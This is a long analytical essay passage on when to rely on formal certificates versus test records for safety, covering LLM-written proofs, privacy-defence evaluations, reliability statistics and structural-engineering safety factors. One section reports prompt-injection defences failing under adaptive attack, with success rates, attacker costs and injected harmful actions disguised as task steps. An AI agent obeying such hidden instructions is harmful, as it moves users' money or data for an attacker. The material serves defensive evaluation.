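For most software, writing a proof used to take so much labour that most companies did better to live with their bugs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. According to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, its 8,700 lines of C code required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

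Language models have changed this quickly because their mistakes do little damage here. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects invalid proofs, and the model can try again. To verify part of the programming language Move, a researcher working with Claude produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker he used, gives an estimate of five to six months for the same work without AI. He still had to supply the new ideas, and one of them took two days.

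The largest effort so far is by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs to find crashes. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. The work took a few weeks.

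Each OSS-Fuzz test feeds random inputs into a library through a particular entry point. The project turned these tests into theorems, which establish that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

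The theorems hold only under narrow conditions. They cover 239 entry points, not whole libraries, and assume a program that runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and laptops use other processors. Work on the common x86 type began to appear a week later, when *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete run of one x86 program. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs, so the theorem holds for the repaired code, not for older copies still in use. Proof attempts failed for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

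Above all, "does not crash" is a weak specification, since a library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it. The project could move fast partly because the existing tests defined what counted as a failure, and most software has no ready-made definition of correct behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) attempted a more demanding specification. It proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust, and a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The trusted part is 250 times smaller than the proof but still three times as long as all of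 seL4's code.

### What people still have to do

A proof checker can't check whether a theorem is the one the developer wanted, so people still have to examine the specification, as Ammann expects. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifying and modelling are already the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an obvious interest in saying so, but their examples are good.

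In one test, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement to formalize: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The tool's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another test, the checker's software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

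The same thing could happen to the email company. If an AI writes the theorem "whenever the approved list is empty and contains the recipient, the payment is safe", the proof will pass, but it won't apply to any payment because an empty list can't contain the recipient. A reviewer should therefore ask to see at least one realistic case that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and one bad program for which the proof fails.

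*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a way of working around this limit. Over five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a chip design, with proofs for many of the parts. He read none of the proofs. Instead, he said what he wanted and read a simplified restatement of each theorem. The checker had confirmed that each restatement followed from the full theorem, so a restatement can be weaker than what the agents proved but not stronger.

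Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could do the same. In the version of the chip he analysed, about 32% of the memory cells (288 of 902) came from designs that the proof checker had examined, and AI agents had written the rest in the usual way. A buyer told only that one person had built a "verified" system in five weeks would expect the checker to have examined more of it.

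When someone else has already written the specification, little human work may remain. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications, each calling for a program and a proof. The model completed 95.0% of them, with up to 50 calls per task. The email company's payment check is a short piece of code with a clear specification, so proving it correct may now take very little work.

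### Counting the whole cost

A developer should compare the certifiable method with the best available heuristic on users' real tasks. The most visible drawback is lower performance, which shows up as images the classifier mislabels, questions VaultGemma can no longer answer, or tasks that an agent restricted by a design such as CaMeL leaves unfinished. Weighting tasks by their value helps, because even if an agent fails at only 5% of requests, those may be the ones customers bought it for.

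The *computing* needed for a certificate has a one-off part and a part that recurs with every use. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its collaborators released in November 2026, proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The proof can expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it does not show that the reply is safe or correct. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparation takes about 39 minutes per model and then serves roughly 16 million requests, so it adds a negligible amount of computing to each one. Generating each proof takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

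A client who can't afford that could buy a weaker guarantee by demanding proofs for a random 1% of replies, without the provider knowing in advance which ones. The average extra computing would fall to about 0.7 times the normal amount. A provider who substituted 300 replies would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection, but one who substituted a single important reply would have a 99% chance.

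Certification also causes *delay* before release and during use. Before release, the developer should count the harm the existing system does during the wait for the proof. A new feature may invalidate much of the old proof and so cause further delay. During use, checking a FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, which would suit an audit better than a conversation.

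The cost that developers most easily forget is *harm from the conservative choice itself*. Some of it consists of benefits forgone, as when conservative calculations keep a reactor below the power at which it could safely run. Some of it comes from users who avoid the safe product. Suppose an agent without any defence sends one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, an agent with the classifier one in 100,000, and an agent with the payment rule one in a million. If a share q of customers find the rule so annoying that they move to an undefended competitor, the average rate among all of them is

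(1 − q) × 0.000001 + q × 0.0001.

This equals the classifier's rate when q is 1/11. So if more than about 9% of customers leave because of the rule, and none would have left because of the classifier, the rule leads to more fraud overall. Customers who stay can also defeat the rule by approving every new recipient without looking. The estimate of how often the certificate's assumptions fail should include these careless approvals.

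A developer can separate the temporary drawbacks of certification from the permanent ones by imagining a perfect prover, which is free and instant and can prove every true statement. It would remove the labour of writing proofs and the hours of verification. It would also certify every network that is actually robust, so nobody would need to train networks to suit loose bounds.

On CIFAR-10, most of the lost accuracy is probably temporary. The guarantee forces an error only if two images with different correct labels are so close that one altered image could have come from either. If each pixel value can change by up to 8 brightness steps, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog would have to differ by no more than 16 steps in every pixel value, which almost never happens with real photographs. Better verifiers and training methods could therefore recover much of the loss, although progress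 for changes of this size has been slow.

Even a perfect prover would not let the email company's agent pay an unapproved supplier, because the specification forbids it. The company would have to change the specification, for example by letting the agent pay a new recipient once the customer has confirmed the name and account number on a phone. The agent would then complete more requests, but the certificate would no longer rule out payments to a thief whose details the customer had confirmed.

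## Judging how much a heuristic's test record shows

If the email company decides that the payment rule drives away too many customers, it will turn to the classifier, which has only test results in its favour. Suppose the classifier caught all 10,000 hidden instructions testers sent. The company should ask how hard the testers tried to get past this particular classifier, and how low a failure rate 10,000 trials can establish even if the testing was excellent.

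### Averages hide the most exposed records

Heuristic privacy defences are meant to protect the people in a model's training data while losing less accuracy than differential privacy does. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five of them on CIFAR-10, all with at least 88% accuracy. They used *membership inference*, an attack meant to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the data learns that he has HIV.

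The attacker trains comparison models with and without the record and checks which kind the target model resembles. Researchers usually report the share of training records the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of records outside the training data.

Aerni and colleagues show what this average can miss with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It reveals whether one particular person's record is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a collection of 50,000 records, this raises the attacker's score by at most 1 in 50,000 over guessing, so the defence passes the usual test. Its result improves further as records are added, even though that one person has no privacy at any collection size.

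Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Across about 20,000 models trained without a defence, the attack identified 4% of the training photographs on average, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs had wrong or ambiguous labels, or showed something odd such as a boat on land. A model can't infer such a photograph's label from other photographs, so it tends to memorize the photograph.

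Few developers could train 20,000 models to find their worst case. Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 photographs designed to be about as exposed as the worst natural ones, and then needed only 64 models per defence. They chose the planted photographs to suit each defence, and changed the attack where the standard one seemed unsuitable. Three of the defences show why this matters:

- HAMP scrambles the confidence figures that a model reports with its labels. The standard attack relies on those figures and identified only 2.1% of the training photographs. A simple attack that looked only at the labels identified almost three times as many.
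- DFKD trains its final model entirely on synthetic images. On average it looked like the most private of the five, but it exposed 72% of the planted photographs, the second-worst result.
- SELENA comes with a proof that its model leaks nothing about a record if the attacker asks only about that record. The proof ignores the effect of one record on the model's answers about similar ones. The attack identified 14% of mislabelled photographs, but 53% when each had a duplicate that might also be in the training data.

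Overall, the usual tests had underestimated the leakage about tenfold. Aerni and colleagues then compared the five defences with the kind of private training that Google used for VaultGemma, but with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, while the ε in this comparison was above 3,000 in one version and above 100 million in another. The second version reached 91% accuracy, and heuristic defences of similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many planted photographs. Two of the five defences were slightly more accurate, at 92–93%, but leaked far more.

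So a certifiable method may still be the best heuristic available after a developer has loosened its setting for accuracy and given up the certificate. A developer who rejects the method at a strict setting should test it at a loose one before choosing something else. However, the evidence for its advantage at a loose setting also comes from tests. Aerni and colleagues used a single collection of small photographs, and they knew of no attack adapted to private training that beat the standard one in their setting.

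### Prompt injection defences under adaptive attack

An *adaptive attack* is a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the developers of several published defences had not tried one. It also points out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, so the developer has to test against many kinds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve recent defences, from simple prompts to specially trained models, and found all twelve vulnerable. The defences had no common test, so the twelve results can't be compared with one another, but they do show that the published figures were misleading.

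Meta-SecAlign is a method of training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Its developers reported attack success rates below 10%, but later adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two features of the training. The training examples contained only weak, fixed attacks. The training also kept the model close to the original, undefended model even on text that contained an attack, where the original behaves badly.

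SecPO, their replacement, changes both. It trains on attacks that another model has refined over up to 240 attempts, and it steers the defended model towards the answer the original model would have given without the hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for agents.

| Version of the model | Attack success, fixed attacks (949 cases) | Attack success, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case (80 cases) |
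|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Compared with no defence, Meta-SecAlign protected just two more of the 80 cases under adaptive attack, while SecPO protected 58 more. A developer who saw only the results for fixed attacks would conclude that Meta-SecAlign had nearly solved the problem and that SecPO was a small refinement. SecPO caused no noticeable performance loss on nine benchmarks of agent tasks, instruction following, science and mathematics. Heuristics can therefore improve a great deal without the kind of performance loss that certified training causes in image classifiers.

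The 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate for cases like these could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. In a separate test of instruction following, three adaptive attacks not used in SecPO's training succeeded at most 13.3% of the time, which supports the result. But Chen and colleagues, like the developers of Meta-SecAlign, tested their own defence. They switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and assumed that the agent always knows which text is untrusted. They warn that stronger attacks may defeat SecPO and do not think prompt injection is solved.

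Whether 8.8% is low enough depends on what the attacker can gain. If outcomes are independent and the email company's tasks resemble those in the test, an attacker who works through eight tasks has a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9125⁸). The company might notice 800 malicious invoices, but the attacker could practise on his own copy of the agent first. A successful attack on SecPO cost $35 on average, compared with $6 for Meta-SecAlign. The $35 cost might protect an agent that can pay strangers at most £50 a day, but not one that can empty an account.

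The victim may not notice a successful attack either, because the agent may still complete the user's task. On another benchmark, it did so in 75 of 140 successful attacks. Many of these attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.

### How much a clean record establishes

Suppose the testing was hard enough, and the classifier still made no mistakes. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

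(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most about one in 3,300 attacks of the kind tested. This means that a worse classifier would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

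The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a single failure increases the testing needed for the same claim by almost 60%.

To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the company needs three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes one second of computing, one machine needs 35 days and 1,000 machines need 50 minutes. For this kind of software, running enough trials is often easy. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers then limit what anyone can claim.

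Chen and colleagues found this problem in a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the model's output, even inside another word, so "indicate" counts as "cat". In 1,024 outputs that they checked by hand, this rule produced 67 false positives. At that rate, three million trials would produce nearly 200,000. A judge that misses real failures is more dangerous, because it can make a bad record look clean.

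The record should also count false alarms separately from missed attacks. If the classifier deletes a harmless sentence, a supplier has to wait for payment, but if it misses an attack, the customer may lose money. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plans. It finds that failure counts that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

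Sorting the failures can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented a crash. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of the other drivers.

### Failures too rare to test for

An often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each of an aircraft's many critical systems adds to the risk.

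By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a failure probability limit of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. If a system just meets this limit, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

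Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. An observer can give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure only after watching it do so for a billion hours already.

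Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

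Combining two unreliable programs reduces failures less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a company uses two classifiers in a row, and each misses one attack in 10,000 on easy texts and one in ten on hard texts. If 1% of texts are hard, each classifier misses about one attack in 900 overall. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both miss about one attack in 830,000. But both miss one in 100 on hard texts, so together they miss about one attack in 10,000 overall, roughly 80 times the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason independently written programs fail together.

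Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely need to act and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time in their example falls from over a million years to 16 months. Flight controls read their sensors at least ten times a second, so they don't qualify. An agent that pays a few invoices a day might qualify if the testers can produce enough realistic invoices.

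Some regulators have refused to rely on such claims. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the UK nuclear industry set one in 10,000 per demand as the lowest failure probability anyone should assume for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower probability has to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

### Evidence from before the tests

The usual reply is that assessors already know how engineers designed the system, which parts they verified and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete *prior distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

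*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less of the assessor, who states only what he can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". The method then uses the prior distribution consistent with that statement that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to self-driving cars.

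They started from a well-known RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car must therefore drive 275 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Suppose the car's designers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and an assessor is 90% confident they succeeded. In the worst case, if they failed, the car is only just worse than a human driver. The odds in the car's favour are 9 to 1 before any driving, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a fatal accident multiplies the odds by about e raised to the power n(p − ε), where p is the human rate and ε is the design goal. This factor must reach 19/9, which takes 69 million miles.

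With only 10% initial confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million miles, about 200 million more than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The strong belief lowers their figure by about the same amount, so an assessor has to justify the initial belief as carefully as the test results.

A certificate for part of the system can help to justify confidence in the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods even if they cannot verify the neural networks that drive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also presents this approach as a way to reduce testing to a feasible amount when confidence is already fairly high.

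A history of successful projects gives weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which a team that has succeeded in all n attempts, with no other evidence available, has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of software later turned out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor has to guess how much confidence a proof deserves.

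Strong prior confidence can also increase the number of test miles needed. To support a limit of about four fatal accidents per billion miles after one has occurred, the assessor with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as one who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Someone who is 90% confident may still think the car is either almost perfect or slightly too dangerous. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car is too dangerous.

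### What a driving record can support

A driving heuristic can build up a convincing record because accidents are fairly common and cars cover enormous distances. Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a company's driverless cars reach 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

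Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. If human drivers would have had, say, 800 such crashes over the same distance, the company's cars had about 144. Random variation would seldom change that count by more than about 24, so the reduction would lie between roughly 79% and 85%. Which drivers the cars are compared with probably matters more, especially if the company chose them. But if the true human crash rate were half the company's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

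Such a record would support a strong claim about injuries in the places and conditions where the cars drove, but a much weaker one about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents in 270 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock estimate are needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. They estimate that showing the cars are 20% better would take about five billion miles.

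The record also would not cover roads the cars have seldom used. If nearly all the miles were on city streets, no one could use the injury crashes there to estimate how often the cars would drive into a construction closure on a freeway.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent and has the same chance of failure as a real use. Testers of AI systems can easily break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the email company generates its three million test invoices from 300 templates, and the classifier always treats invoices from the same template alike. The company then has only 300 independent trials, so it can claim a limit of one failure in 100 instead of one in a million. Running 1,000 copies of the classifier doesn't help, because they all have the same weaknesses.

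A heuristic's failure rate in trials may not hold when conditions change. A classifier tested on English invoices may have a different failure rate on Polish ones, and no formula converts one rate into the other. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with ordinary software in 1993. The same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others. A developer can run new trials under the new conditions or limit the reliability claim to the old ones.

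An update creates a new system, whose failure rate may differ from the old one's. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old record still counts as evidence about the new system. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, which was enough for 95% confidence in the earlier example, and its maker then installs new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If he is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatal accident, and if he is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million.

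The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that the first version needed. The assessor was 90% confident from the start that the first version met its design goal, but he believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the first. An AI developer who retrains a model every month faces this problem each time, because he can't repeat a year of use by real customers as he can an automated test.

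Releasing a system in stages makes the problem more manageable. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and co-authors in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. Predictions about short periods are easier to defend. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure a 91% chance of getting through the next 100, even with no other evidence.

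An attacker breaks the assumption most completely, because he chooses the trials and learns from each failed attempt. The three million clean trials then show only that he needs an input unlike those the testers used. When testing against attacks, the company should record what the testers knew about the classifier, how many attempts they made on each task and how much they spent. If skilled testers with full knowledge of the classifier had to spend £50,000 to steal £500, most thieves would choose another target. The company would have to repeat the tests whenever attacks became cheaper.

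## Setting a safety margin: how structural codes chose theirs

Even good tests don't cover every attack or condition, so the email company has to decide how large a safety margin to add for the ones its tests missed. Structural engineers have been setting such margins for over a century. They relied partly on statistics, but they also relied on precedent more than an outsider might expect.

### One factor, set by judgement

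Until the 1960s, American building codes handled uncertainty with a single safety factor. A designer calculated the stress in a beam under the expected load and kept it below a fixed share of the yield stress, at which steel starts to deform permanently. Limiting stress to 60% of yield gives a safety factor of 5/3. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood calls such a factor a value judgement by the people who wrote the standard; nobody knew how likely a beam was to fail if it met that standard.

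Safety factors differed by material. Designers could stress steel beams to 66% of their yield stress, but timber to only 20–25% of the strength of small, flawless samples. These figures come from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards by Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two others. The limits reflected engineers' sense of how much each material varied. Committees kept using safety factors because the structures stood, and mostly lowered them over the years, as pressure vessel committees also did.

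A single safety factor can protect much less than it seems to when two loads oppose each other. The 1980 report gives the example of a tower whose weight compresses one side with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls the same side apart with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can bear 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind's pull rises by only 20%, to 600, the net pull reaches the material's limit of 200. The report links the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

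AI developers can make the same mistake with a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attacks, and the developer plans for 2% to get through instead of 1%. A drop in the blocking rate to 98% would use up this entire safety factor of 2, which the developer may think is generous.

### Strength, load and the reliability index

*Load and resistance factor design* replaced the single factor with several. It starts from the fact that strength and load both vary. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), measures the distance between them with the *reliability index*, β:

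β = ln(R/Q) / √(VR² + VQ²)

R is the average strength and Q the average load. VR and VQ are their relative spreads (standard deviation divided by average). If average strength equals average load, the logarithm is zero and so is β. A higher β means strength would have to be unusually low, or load unusually high, before the structure failed.

Galambos works through a steel floor beam that runs over three supports spaced 28 feet apart. The average load produces a bending moment of 2,333 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). About two-thirds of this comes from *dead load*, the weight of the building itself, and the rest from *live load*, such as people and furniture. Dead load has a spread of 0.10 and live load 0.25, which gives the total load a spread of 0.11. The beam's strength has a spread of 0.13, which combines variation in the steel, in the beam's dimensions and in the accuracy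 of the strength formula. Galambos took the figures for the formula's accuracy from 41 laboratory tests.

He then designed the beam three times. The first two designs follow different parts of the same 1978 steel specification.

| Rules | Weight of beam, pounds per foot | Average strength, kip-inches | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowable stress | 62 | 6,065 | 5.6 |
| Plastic design | 50 | 4,254 | 3.5 |
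| New load and resistance factors | 50 | 4,254 | 3.5 |

For the first row, ln(6,065/2,333) is 0.955, the square root is 0.170, and 0.955/0.170 is 5.6. Galambos seems to have mistakenly multiplied the nominal strength by 1.17, since his own data give 1.11. With 1.11, the values of β would be about 5.3 and 3.2, and the gap between them would be the same.

The allowable-stress rules considered only the most highly stressed point, over the middle support. But when a continuous steel beam yields there, other parts of it take up more of the load, and plastic design counts this extra capacity. The first part of the specification therefore required 24% more steel than the second for the same beam under the same load. If the logarithm of R/Q is normally distributed, a β of 3.5 means a failure probability of about one in 4,300, and 5.6 means one in 90 million. This difference was probably unintended,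 and no one could have seen it without β.

The new rules give each source of uncertainty its own factor. For this beam the designer checks that

0.85 × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load.

Live load gets the larger factor because it varies more. Suppose two roofs each have an average strength of twice their average load, with a spread in strength of 0.13. On a heavy concrete roof, nearly all the load is the roof's own weight, with a spread of 0.10, so β is 4.2. On a light roof, nearly all the load is snow, with a spread of 0.26, so β is 2.4. Both roofs have a safety factor of 2, but the light roof is hundreds of times more likely to fail.

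### Where the target came from

A designer who uses the new rules never has to calculate β. The people who write the rules use it to choose the factors, so they must first decide how large it should be. Ellingwood, Galambos and their colleagues started by calculating the β that existing rules already produced, rather than working backwards from an acceptable number of deaths per year.

They did this for beams, columns, walls and connections in steel, concrete, aluminium, timber and masonry. The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. The typical value was about 3.0 for gravity loads (the weight of the building plus its occupants or snow), 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes. The team made these typical values its targets, and wrote that the new rules should lead to essentially the same designs overall as accepted practice, with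 fewer inconsistencies.

The team then searched for the load factors that came closest to the targets across many load combinations, treating too much strength and too little as equally bad. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team set it at 1.2 because it doubted that the profession would accept less. It also followed tradition in keeping a higher β, about 4, for bolts and welds. A connection failure is very serious compared with the cost of making the connection stronger.

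American bridge engineers later followed the same procedure. ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column by the engineer Dennis Mertz, explains that they analysed a sample of bridges designed under the older rules and found that a member, such as a girder, had an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. They made that average, which corresponds to a β of 3.5, the target for new bridges.

### The case for copying the past, and against it

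Copying existing practice preserves a record of success that engineers would otherwise find hard to quantify. It also makes crude statistics less harmful, because much of an imperfect formula's error cancels out when engineers apply it to both old and new designs. Taken literally, a β of 3.0 means that one member in 740 fails, but members in real buildings fail far less often. If the team had instead demanded one failure in a million, a β of 4.75, the formula with the spreads for Galambos's beam would have required about 35% more strength in beams that were already performing well.

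Galambos therefore calls this kind of reliability "notional". He attributes actual structural failures to errors and omissions, whereas β covers only natural variation in loads and strengths. If an engineer forgets a load or a welder skips a weld, the assumptions behind β are false. A larger margin may happen to help, but inspection and independent checking are the proper defences.

The main objection is that calibration carries old mistakes into the new rules. Taken literally, the earthquake target of 1.75 means a 4% chance of failure, about 30 times the figure for gravity loads. The 1980 report offered the profession four responses. Engineers could show that their simplified calculations exaggerate wind and earthquake loads, so true safety is higher, show that buildings are stronger against gravity than they need to be, explain why less safety is appropriate against wind and earthquakes,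 or raise the factors. The team saw arguments for and against all four, kept the lower targets and left the debate to others.

A clean record may also mean only that a structure has not yet been tested, as when a building has never been through a severe earthquake. Ellingwood recalls that investigations after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and other disasters of the period revealed deficiencies in the codes.

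Mertz points out that some short bridges have girders with a β as low as 1.5, or 6 failures in 100, yet engineers do not regard these bridges as unsafe. This is partly because when one girder starts to give way, the neighbouring girders usually take some of its load, so a bridge is safer than its individual girders. But that does not explain why 3.5 is the right target for a girder, and Mertz concedes that the level of safety is still "relatively subjective".

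Guidance for writers of American bridge codes recommends that, when data are poor, they lean towards the level of safety in past successful practice and use reliability theory to check whether that practice is too cautious or not cautious enough. This is sensible for bridges because there is so much past practice to draw on. Ellingwood limits the case for judgement to technologies that are stable or change slowly. When methods change fast, he argues, learning by trial and error may have unacceptable consequences, and engineers need a more quantitative approach. But fast change also makes the data for that approach go out of date.

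### Better data, the same target

Bridge engineers have since checked their margin against much more data. The original calibration relied on a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, used weighing records for 34 million vehicles at 37 sites in 18 states. They found that bridges designed to the existing rules still had a β of about 3.5, and they kept that level.

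What changed was the way the rules divide the margin between load and strength. The existing rule for a steel girder, leaving out the road surface, is

1.25 × dead load + 1.75 × traffic load ≤ strength.

Nowak and Iatsko recommend

1.20 × dead load + 1.60 × traffic load ≤ 0.9 × strength.

The load factors are lower, but the designer may now count on only 90% of the strength, so the required strength can still be higher than before. If dead load and traffic load are both 1, the old rule requires a strength of 3.00 and the new one 3.11.

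The larger sample also showed that the traffic load in the rules was too low for short spans compared with the loads trucks actually produced, and Nowak and Iatsko conclude that it has to rise. Thousands of times more data therefore led to better factors and a specific correction, but engineers could not determine from the data how safe a bridge ought to be.

### Load and strength in a capability test

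Frontier developers need margins for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company measures its models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the number of hours an expert would need. The model's true ability corresponds to the load, because a more capable model puts more strain on the company's safeguards. The strength corresponds to the ability at which those safeguards would no longer be enough.

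With invented figures, the calculation might go as follows. Experts put the threshold at 60 hours on average, with a spread of 0.2. The model scores 20 hours in the test. With earlier models, however, users eventually got 1.5 times as much out of the model as the testers had, with a spread of 0.3. The best estimate of the load is therefore 30 hours, and

β = ln(60/30) / √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.9,

or about one chance in 36 that the model is already over the threshold. Had the company taken the 20 hours at face value, it would have calculated a β of 3.0. A test that misses a third of a model's ability can thus make β look more than half as large again as it is.

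The formula carries over easily, but the numbers that go into it don't. AI developers lack three things that structural engineers had.

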